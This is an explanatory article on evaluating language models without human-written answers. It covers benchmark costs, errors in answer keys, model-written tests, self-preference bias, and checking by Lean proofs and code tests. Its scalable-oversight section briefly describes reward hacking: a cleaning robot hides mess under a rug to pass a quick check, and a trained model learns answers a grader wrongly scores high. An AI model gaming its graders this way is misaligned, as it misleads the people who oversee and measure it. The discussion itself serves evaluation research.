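# Automated evaluation of language models without human-annotated answers

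## Why measuring a model's abilities depends on human experts

Label-free evaluation means measuring or ranking the abilities of language models without correct answers from people. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Models are usually tested with something like a school exam. People write the questions and work out the answers, then people, or a script that holds the answers, mark the responses. In hard subjects, people qualified to do this are scarce and expensive, they make mistakes, and nobody knows the answers to some questions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to evaluate models without human answers, or with human answers to only a few of the questions in a large test.

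### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, a set of reference answers that a script uses to score the responses. Evaluators use the resulting success rate to estimate a capability, meaning what a model can do on a defined kind of task, of which the items are only a sample.

Humanity's Last Exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), is one example. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled it with nearly 1,000 subject experts. Its 2,500 public questions range from closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm to the tendons around a small bone in hummingbirds. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The model being tested gives an explanation, a final answer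 and a confidence level. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the answer key. It is instructed not to attempt the problem or argue for any other answer, so it relies entirely on the key to decide what is correct.

Because the items are a sample, the success rate carries sampling error. For $n$ independent items and a success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

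and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the exam. With 2,500 items this gives a margin of 1.7 points either way, which is the figure the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI print beside the score. With 100 items the margin would be 8.5 points, too wide to separate most competing models.

The margin of error accounts for chance in which questions were chosen for the test, but not for mistakes in the answer key. Ground truth is the correct answer or verdict for an item, whether or not anyone knows it. A human label is an answer or grade supplied by a person, which evaluators use as the best available substitute for ground truth. The two match so often on easy material that people ignore the distinction, but they differ on a sizable share of expert-level items.

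### The work people do, and its price

People write a benchmark's tasks, supply the answers, and grade the responses. A multiple-choice test needs almost no human grading, while an essay test may have no single right answer to supply but still take people weeks to grade.

Experts are needed first to write the questions. A question that every current model can answer doesn't help distinguish the best ones, so the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted a submission only if several leading models got it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to get about 13,000 questions past that filter, and reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed these down further. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Even a test made this carefully becomes outdated quickly. GPT-4o, one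 of the models used in the original filter, scored 2.7%, but by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro scored about 40% on the text-only questions.

The cost per problem is clearer in research mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a problem set called ExpertMath to test a way of grading solutions by how much they help with easier related questions. They paid problem writers roughly $600 for each package of one main problem, up to two variants and reference solutions, or about $42,000 for 70 packages. With only 70 main problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of nearly 12 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points would take some 1,070 main problems and cost about $640,000.

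Supplying the answers takes longer and produces more errors than the prices suggest. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

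For Humanity's Last Exam the organizers did not expect reviewers to check each solution in full. Many submissions were too specialized for that. The difficulty filter probably made matters worse, since a question passes when the models' answers differ from the key, and a question with a wrong key passes easily. Several groups have since counted the damage, and they counted different things:

- The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, then took each objection back to the author. They put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions the rate was about 18%, and it rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag an item.
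- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close reading of 99 physics questions, all text-only and all requiring several steps of reasoning. For 16 of them the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 items with outside experts, model-generated solutions and internal reviewers at the technology company Alibaba. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

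The first two counts, at around one item in six, are closer to an error rate for the answer key than the three-quarters in the last result. That figure includes some revisions that changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring, and "uncertain" items, which the reviewers could not settle. If one in six of the key's answers is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 83%.

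An answer key can score any number of models with almost no extra work, but open-ended tasks have no such key, so experts have to grade each new model's responses. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models advise European executives, for instance on a personnel decision that involves a German works council. Forty-seven specialists wrote 413 tasks, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good response must do. Two specialists independently graded each of six models' responses against the checklist and a five-part rubric, and ranked the six by preference. The responses averaged about 7,500 words. Each grader spent around five hours on a task, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total.

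That averages close to 700 hours per model. Adding a seventh model would take at least as long, and the graders would have to reread some of the old responses to rank the new model against the others. They would also have to be the same graders, or the new scores would not be comparable with the old. Arnal and colleagues concede that this becomes less feasible over time, because the organization loses access to those experts. Their company, Sovrano AI, argues from the same study that human grading remains the best method for such tasks. If both are right, the best available measurement goes out of date when the next model is released.

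Mathematical proofs are also difficult to check, though judging them depends less on taste. Epoch AI calls checking proofs written in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive". For ExpertMath, reviewers had to compare the final answer of each of 630 model solutions with the reference and then read the derivation, since a flawed argument can produce a correct answer. Son and colleagues also cite two researchers who used ChatGPT to settle a question about a well-known optimization algorithm. They judged about 80% of its arguments incorrect, and it took an expert to find that out each time. In June 2026, the second round of First Proof tested models on ten research-level problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got "six or seven" basically right, so the score was a range even with only ten problems and experts on hand.

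Evaluators also need people to take the test, an expense that published scores often leave out. A model's 40% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether specialists reach 90% or 30%. Epoch AI offered each participant in its *FrontierMath competition* $150 for four and a half hours, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool. A typical problem takes several hours, so each person could attempt very few. Arnal and colleagues could get expert-written responses for only 33 of their 413 tasks. On those 33, the experts met the study's passing standard 92% of the time, while the best model met it on 57% of the full set.

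### Oversight for training and oversight for measurement

AI safety researchers first encountered the shortage of expert attention as a problem in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described this problem, called scalable oversight, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The developer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. One proposal was to show the robot its true reward in only a small fraction of attempts while counting its performance in all of them. The paper suggested trying this on simple tasks, with the reward revealed at random 10% of the time.

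In that example the inspector can recognize a clean office, given enough time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes skill more. It defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective after models begin to reach broadly human-level performance. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties: the cost of frequent human evaluation and behavior too complex for people to evaluate. The shorter definition, supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task, addresses the second difficulty.

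This kind of supervision can serve different purposes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes AI judges, which score a model's behavior during training, from AI monitors, which watch it after release. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to measurement as "scalable benchmarking", in which language models annotate the test set and human experts verify a portion of it. Even in the experiments of Bowman and colleagues, where people without expertise supervise a model, experts must measure at the end whether the supervision worked.

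Training, monitoring and evaluation make different demands on the grader. During training, the model changes in response to the grades, so it can learn to give answers that the grader mistakenly scores too high. A monitor has to judge each action correctly, because one missed action may cause harm. An evaluator who only wants to know how good a model is needs an accurate average score or the correct ranking of several models, and can get either from a grader that is often wrong about individual answers.

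Some algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose a grader accepts a share $\alpha$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $\beta$ of the correct ones. A model whose true success rate is $a$ then receives, on average, the score

$$a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha = \alpha + a(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Suppose both error rates are 0.2, so one verdict in five is wrong. A model that succeeds half the time still scores 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. A model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 68%. That score is too low, but the better model still scores higher, and an evaluator who knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could calculate the true success rates.

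The grader reliably ranks models in the right order only if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another 55%, and the grader accepts 80% of correct answers from both. If it accepts 20% of the stronger model's wrong answers but 40% of the weaker model's, because those are more persuasive, the stronger model scores 56% and the weaker one 62%. Adding more questions would not fix the ranking, because it reduces sampling error but not the grader's bias.

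The EuroExec grades were noisy but produced a stable ranking of the models. When two specialists ranked the same six responses, their orders had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34, which means they put any two responses in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet about 100 of the 413 tasks would have been enough to separate each model from its neighbor in the rubric ranking with statistical confidence, so an evaluator who wanted only the ranking could have saved most of the grading hours. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same ranking, except that the harsh group did not clearly separate the top two models.

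When Zhai and colleagues rescored seven models on the revised text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, every score rose by 8 to 12 points, and the order of the models did not change. These gains are several times the sampling margin, so the old scores could have badly misled anyone who used them to decide whether a model had passed a fixed threshold. If wrong answer keys had caused the same share of every model's correct answers to be marked wrong, the strongest models would have gained most, but the two strongest gained least. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. The flawed questions evidently did not affect all models equally, which could have changed the ranking if the scores had been closer. The corrected key may still contain errors, because the reviewers used model solutions to help find doubtful questions, and an error that the models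 shared with the key would have been harder to notice.

### Costly, unreliable and missing labels

Complaints about the shortage of human labels run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the only obstacle to getting labels is the cost of hiring experts. A specialist can solve the problem or grade the response, and other specialists would agree with the result. Most FrontierMath problems are like this once someone has corrected them. In these cases, an evaluator can use a cheap method for most of the labeling and have experts label a small sample to measure how far off the cheap method is.

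Buying more labels may not help when the labels are unreliable. If graders disagree at random, as people do over the tone of a business memo, averaging more of their labels brings the estimate closer to a stable value, but if they all rely on the same outdated textbook, the average converges on the textbook's mistake. An independent check helps with shared errors like this, such as a second derivation or a reviewer who knows the one old paper that settles the point. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report several cases from their own audits in which a reviewer knew of such a paper.

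Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark made entirely of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs a verifier program on each proposed solution, and a mathematician confirms it before it counts. This works because someone could write a program that recognizes a solution without knowing one beforehand, but nobody can write such a program for many research questions.

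One test can contain all three. Reviewers examined the Humanity's Last Exam items that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check. They could settle nearly all the mathematics answers, and found 37% of them wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers undecided. Some of the undecided answers may need only a paid specialist in the right field, while others may rest on conventions that specialists dispute.

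Missing labels also make it hard to check an automated grader. A researcher can buy a few hundred labels if they are merely costly, and see how often the grader agrees with them. But if none exist, the researcher has to test the grader on a surrogate dataset, a set of questions with known answers, and assume that it performs the same way on the questions without them. Questions with known answers are usually easier, and a grader's mistakes may well change as the questions get harder.

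## Tests written by language models

The most direct way to replace a human test writer is to ask a language model for questions and answers. The model can write thousands in an afternoon, on any subject, and produce a new set whenever the old one turns up in training data. But the answer key is only as accurate as the model's own knowledge. If a model wrote a test from memory and then gave the same answers when taking it, it would score 100% even if half the key were wrong. A better model would lose a mark each time it correctly answered a question that the key had wrong. The model that writes the questions therefore needs some advantage over the models that answer them.

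### Questions drawn from documents

The model that writes a test usually has a source text that the model taking the test doesn't see. Given a paragraph about the Seven Years' War, even a small model can write a question about the year in which French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg and copy the answer from the text. The model taking the test has to recall the date. A model that reads well can therefore write a test on facts it could not have recalled without the text.

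Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, turned this idea into a pipeline:

1. The evaluator chooses documents that cover the subject, such as a textbook. A program splits them into sections, so that questions come from the whole text.
2. A language model reads each section and lists topics that would make difficult questions for an expert.
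3. For each topic, the same model writes a question, the correct answer and an explanation of why it is correct. The explanation never appears in the test. It is there to make a wrong answer less likely.
4. The models under evaluation take the test without the documents. A script marks multiple-choice answers. For open-ended questions a judge, meaning a language model that grades answers, compares each response with the key.

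This sequence does not filter out individual bad questions. Majurski and Matuszek had another model rate the questions for clarity and correctness, which showed that some models were unsuitable for writing questions, but they left adding a checker to the sequence for future work.

One study compared model-written tests with human-written ones, using twelve datasets in which each question came with a short passage. It sampled 100 passages from each dataset, had models write new questions about them, and gave both tests to thirteen models. Before the comparison, a model had reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had written the wrong answer options.

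Pearson's correlation shows how closely the accuracies on the two tests agree. Spearman's shows how closely the order of the models agrees, and for $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places by which model $i$ moves between the two rankings. The first row of the table pools questions from five of the models.

| Question writer | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: order | Open-ended: accuracy | Open-ended: order |
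|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

With thirteen models, a Spearman correlation of 0.91 means that a model's position typically differs by 1.6 places between the two rankings, and a correlation of 0.61 means that it differs by 3.3 places. Majurski and Matuszek write that none of their findings change with the question format, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.91 to 0.61.

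The table also shows that it is hard to pick a question writer. GPT-4.1 did worse than Llama 4 Maverick on every measure, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long, detailed questions that nearly every model got nearly all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek could see this because they had human questions for comparison. An evaluator with a new set of documents has no such questions and would first have to try out question writers on a surrogate dataset.

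The most demanding trial used free college textbooks to generate questions imitating six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The generated questions did not cover the same topics as the originals, but models' results on the two sets still correlated, at 0.83 for rank order and 0.78 for accuracy.

### Questions written from a one-line description

For evaluators without suitable documents, *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) generates a test from a one-sentence description of the task, such as assessing interactions between drugs. Models from a pool take turns as question writer, test-taker and judge. The question writer first lists the ways in which cases can differ, here severity, mechanism and type of patient, and then the variations in wording that should not change the answer. It writes a scoring rubric, and finally a question for each sampled combination of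 features. The test-takers answer, and judge models from several companies score the answers against the rubric.

A plain average of those scores would include questions that every model finds easy and judges whose scores are worthless. CoEval therefore gives more weight to questions on which the models' scores are far apart, and to judges who tend to agree with the rest of the panel. In simplified form, model $m$ receives the score

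$$S_m = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j u_i\, w_j\, s_{ijm}}{\sum_i \sum_j u_i\, w_j}$$

where $s_{ijm}$ is judge $j$'s score for the model's answer to question $i$, $u_i$ is the weight of the question and $w_j$ the weight of the judge. If every model gets 0.9 on a question, $u_i$ is close to zero.

Apartsin and Aperstein tested question and judge weighting on thirteen models, using science questions with known answers. The unweighted average gave a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking. Weighting the questions raised it to 0.94, weighting the judges to 0.92, and weighting both to 0.95. Nearly half the questions received almost no weight, as did a judge that the researchers had set to score at random.

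Neither weight depends on correctness. A confusing question can spread out models' scores as well as a good one can, and judges that share a mistake agree with each other. When Apartsin and Aperstein combined five judges that shared an error with four sound ones, the faulty group received all the weight and the ranking was reversed.

The paper's headline figure is a correlation of 0.86 between the judges' scores and actual correctness, based on 573 answers that three models gave to 191 questions from public science datasets. This tests the judges but not the question writing, which is the more unusual part of the system. CoEval wrote its own tests on drug interactions, clinical reasoning and law, but there was no known ranking of the models to check those results against. The evidence for these tests is that the smallest of three models came last each time and that the judges mostly agreed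 on the order.

Tests written by language models are cheap. One study with four tasks produced 7,978 evaluations for $5.89, less than a tenth of a cent each, so a team could rerun the whole test for every new model. New questions also protect against memorization. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a tiny model on 200 public science questions until it scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 questions it was not trained on, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. CoEval's questions shared no run of 13 words with five public benchmarks, although a reworded copy of an old question would also pass that check.

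### Searching for unknown strengths and weaknesses

Both of these systems need someone who already knows what to test, while others search for abilities and failures that nobody had thought to look for.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to propose topics within a field such as history or economics and write 50 questions on each. GPT-4 worked from Wikipedia articles that were not given to the tested model. In mathematics, it wrote Python code to compute the answers, so it could include calculations it might have gotten wrong without code. After each round, it received the tested model's accuracy on every topic so far, and its next proposals shifted toward topics that looked hard. A run had eight rounds of five topics each and cost about $15.

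The final choice among the topics rests on three quantities. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is how far the models' accuracies lie from their average. For novelty, a regression predicts each model's accuracy on the topic from its results on older benchmarks, and

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\text{predicted accuracy}, \text{actual accuracy})$$

To avoid trivia, Li and colleagues included history, economics and science topics only if their Wikipedia articles had at least 500,000 views. One topic the search found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in existing economics tests but sixteenth on this topic.

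AutoBencher rewards disagreement with human-written tests, whereas the usual goal, which Majurski and Matuszek share, is agreement. Low agreement could reflect a real gap in a model's knowledge or bad questions, and the correlation is the same in either case. Picking the most surprising of some forty topics also favors chance results. These may disappear in the larger set of questions that AutoBencher writes on the chosen topic, but a systematic fault in the questions would remain.

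*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the "scientist", tests another, the "subject", on almost any task that fits in a text prompt. The scientist sees a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task and writes the code that sets and scores it. It then checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. A program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards its proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

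With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 tasks, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to perform three arithmetic operations in a row.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a later system that reduces the amount of testing. The system has a model divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, with more than 8,500 tasks in total. It then uses the results so far to estimate performance on untested capabilities and to choose which one to test next.

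### Wrong and confused questions

People who checked generated questions found that most were sound. Majurski and Matuszek read 120 questions from their MMLU-Pro imitation and judged 111 correct, an error rate of 7.5%. Crowd workers found errors in 5% of AutoBencher's questions (about 3% in mathematics and economics, and 7% in history and science). In the survey by Lu and colleagues, participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. These results are all better than the error rate of one in six for Humanity's Last Exam, but the generated questions are far easier, and mostly non-specialists checked them.

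Some faults are easy to spot. A question refers to "the text", which the test-taker can't see, or asks for an equation with a certain property when many would do and the key lists one. Others slip through, even among the examples that researchers chose to print:

- Lu and colleagues present a task about reconstructing a solid from its outlines as a surprising success. The front view is a square with sides of 4 units and a triangle 3 units high on top, so it is 7 units tall. The side view is 5 units tall. No object has both outlines.
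- They present another task as a puzzling failure. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place. But after the capitalizing there is no lowercase "dog" left to replace, so its answer is right if the instructions are taken literally.
- One of CoEval's sample questions concerns a pregnant woman who is also taking oral contraceptives. The feature list called for a pregnant patient, and the question writer supplied one without adjusting the rest of the case.

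All three read smoothly, and a hurried reviewer could easily pass them.

A language model that writes questions from a document may still draw on its own knowledge. Only 104 of the 120 questions that Majurski and Matuszek read had full support in the source passage. Of the 20 physics questions, 6 did not, usually because the model had filled in something from memory. The additions were mostly correct. In one rejected question, the answer key gives the protective film on stainless steel as chromium oxide, but the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". The film is mainly chromium oxide, so part of the objection was that the model had gone beyond its source.

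### Tests that favor their author

Errors in the key matter more because they tend to lower other models' scores more than the score of the model that made them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage with seven models. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy, and compared the result on the model's own test with the result on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the group averages 60%, a gain of 0.103 is about six percentage points.

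The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. When a model only reworded human questions in mathematics, its advantage was 0.02. When it wrote the questions but o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, supplied the answers, the advantage was about 0.025. When it wrote only the answer key, for human questions, the advantage was 0.092. In both subjects the key accounted for most of the bias, because a model that gets an answer wrong while writing the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test. A source document should reduce this part of the bias, since it can supply the answer, but it does much less about a model's tendency to favor certain topics and wording.

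*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used translation to test models without an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations, placing itself 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than the other two placed it. When an independent scoring program graded the translations instead, this advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 ranks, so writing the texts and grading the translations both seem to contribute.

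The bias came partly from bad writing. Gemini repeated the same phrases over and over in 22% of its texts, and models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. The effect may be much smaller in English. Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training data because models translate widely spoken ones almost perfectly, which leaves little room to measure a bias.

A model may also have an advantage on tests written by another model from the same company. *League of LLMs*, which has eight models evaluate one another in mathematics and programming, found higher scores when OpenAI models evaluated one another. CoEval can exclude any judge made by the same company as the model under test, but this rule applies only to grading, so a model can still take a test written by one of its company's other models.

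Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models write a test together. The models pool ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and revise their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. The combined test gives more weight to test writers whose results resemble those of the whole group. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Some of the models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training, which inflated their scores on the human-written tests and made the generated tests appear biased against them.

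### How hard the questions can get

Li and colleagues state that without outside help, a model can't write questions hard enough to evaluate a model stronger than itself. Xu and colleagues' translation experiments show one way a model's tests can end up too easy. When asked for a text together with its English translation, instead of the text alone, the models wrote texts that they could translate better, although they hadn't been asked for easier ones. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73.

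A model that writes questions from a document can test knowledge it doesn't have itself. The document helps less with testing reasoning. A question answered in the passage mostly tests whether a model knows the passage, and the question writer can only ask for an inference beyond the passage if it can make that inference correctly itself. Majurski and Matuszek concede that their approach is "not yet suitable for evaluating the absolute frontier of model capability". A stronger question writer would help, but there is no stronger model to write questions for the strongest one available.

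Errors in the answer key also limit the score a perfect model can get, as they do on Humanity's Last Exam, and a model that shares some of the errors can score higher. With 7.5% of the key's answers wrong, this hardly matters among models that score 60%, but it could determine the ranking of models that score above 90%. Lu and colleagues found that their automated grades matched human verdicts well on most tasks, but noticeably less often on tasks that people rated very difficult.

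### Rankings, levels and coverage

A generated test can rank models roughly correctly even when its scores mean very little. On a multiple-choice test written by GPT-4.1 mini, almost every model scored near 100%, yet the rank correlation was 0.75. AutoBencher searches for hard topics, so a low score on its tests partly reflects the choice of topics. Lu and colleagues' system adjusts the difficulty to the model being tested, so success rates from separate runs can't be compared. To compare Llama 3 8B with GPT-4o, the researchers had to give Llama the tasks that the system had found for GPT-4o.

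A claim about absolute performance, such as "this model handles 80% of drug-interaction cases correctly", requires a reliable answer key and questions that resemble real cases in kind and frequency. CoEval samples combinations of features from a list that a model generated. That may be enough to show which model is better, but it gives no reason to think that pregnant patients, for example, appear in the test as often as in a clinic.

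Even the rankings are more accurate in these trials than they would be in practice, because the models tested differ widely in ability. CoEval's thirteen models range from GPT-4o down to Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, and almost any sensible test would get most of that order right. Evaluators usually want to choose between two or three close competitors. On CoEval's clinical questions, the top two models scored 0.873 and 0.864, which was too close for the test to show which was better.

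The ranking of models also depends on the test's subject. Apartsin and Aperstein generated 25 questions in each of four fields and ranked six models in each field. Three different models came first, and the average Kendall correlation between the fields' rankings was only 0.19. Some of this variation is due to chance because there were so few questions, but GPT-4o mini's drop from first in clinical reasoning to fifth in mathematics probably isn't.

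No one has shown that a search like Lu and colleagues' covers a model's abilities. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as both the scientist, which proposes the tasks, and the subject produced similar collections of tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the system found 2,873 tasks instead of 1,330. Many were of kinds that GPT-4o had never proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. The similarity between the first runs therefore reflected the kinds of tasks GPT-4o tends to propose at least as much as its ability to do them.

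## Answers that a program, a later event or an easier question can check

When a language model writes an answer key, its mistakes go into the key, but some tasks don't need one. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody has seen before, run a program on test inputs, or detect that an agent has obtained a protected file. A forecast turns out right or wrong when the event happens. People still have to do some work for each task, but not for each answer, so evaluating a hundred models takes them little more effort than evaluating one.

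### Formal proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a proof assistant that AI developers often use, a person or a model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, even if the proof is ugly or too long for anyone to read. A rejection is less informative, because the idea may be sound and the proof may only be missing a step.

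In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Two spaces are topologically the same if a correspondence that is continuous in both directions links them, and smoothly the same if the correspondence is also smooth in both directions. The conjecture is that any smooth space topologically the same as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. One counterexample refutes this, and OpenAI proved in Lean that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build report showing that Lean accepted the proof with its standard axioms and no admitted steps (placeholders for unproved parts).

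The Lean proof covers only part of OpenAI's six papers. The papers also contain an argument that infinitely many such spaces exist, but OpenAI left this result out of the formal theorem. The lead paper obtains its counterexamples by a different method from the Lean proof, using a construction that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof of this method "maybe it is nonsense!", and started a public project to write one. Until someone finishes it, specialists have to check the argument by reading it.

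Someone must also check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces the steps from a problem in ordinary language to a final score and finds mathematical certainty in only one, the kernel's check of the proof against the formal statement. The first question in the audit of OpenAI's result on the website Go Check Yourself was whether the Lean statement matched the conjecture without hidden extra assumptions.

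Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, but it is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers but fails for Lean's natural numbers, because (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, also lists missing brackets, confusion between "for all" and "there exists", and conditions the translator forgot to copy.

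Experts make such mistakes often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from the journal into Lean and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched for errors and found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Seven other theorems were false as printed because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. By October 2026 the Formal Conjectures collection held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several. Automatic translation can be less reliable than its published accuracy suggests. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) cites a translation model with a reported accuracy of 97% that scored 67% when a Lean expert judged its output.

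A bad translation can raise or lower a score. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a widely used set of competition problems, found 16 that have no solution as written, so every system fails them. In other problems the Lean version is easier than the original, for example because it covers only non-negative numbers. These easier versions are harder to notice because they just produce a pass, while an impossible problem may attract attention when every system fails it or someone proves the opposite.

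Once the statements are right, comparing systems takes little human effort, because nobody has to decide whose proofs are more convincing. By October 2, 2026, Axiom Prover, a system from the company Axiom Math, had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, and the next best system had 34.

### Code run against tests

Programmers usually check a program by running it on examples and comparing the output with what they expect. The benchmark SWE-bench does this with real software. A model gets a bug report from an open-source project and has to change the code to fix the bug. A script then runs the project's existing tests and the tests that the developers added when they fixed the bug.

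A pass guarantees only that the program behaved as expected on those tests. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but wrongly counts 2100 as one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes wrong passes on SWE-bench to tests that never run the code affected by the patch, and to tests that run it but accept behavior that is only superficially right.

*UTBoost* (2025) measured how often wrong patches pass by generating extra tests and running them on patches that had already passed. The new tests showed that 170 of 599 patches (28.4%) were wrong on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had screened. But the extra tests revealed gaps in the original tests for only 36 tasks, so these rates probably don't apply to every patch that models have submitted to the benchmark.

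Some incorrect patches fix the reported bug but break something else. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches were wrong because they also changed other behavior. A test written for the original bug is unlikely to catch such a change. The same study found that some of the developers' tests check coding conventions, so they can reject a patch that works.

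An evaluator can also use a model to find weaknesses in the tests. In the second stage of SWE-ABS, the system writes plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. The new tests must not depend too closely on the developers' fix, or they will reject a correct solution that works differently. Someone still has to know what the program should do in cases the bug report doesn't mention.

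A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a specification, a precise description of what the program must do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of such specifications in Lean, found that a specification can be too loose or too strict, or can encode just one reading of an ambiguous description. Even people who examined the specifications directly could miss subtle errors, and some defects became apparent only when Claude tried to write the proofs.

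### Simulated environments

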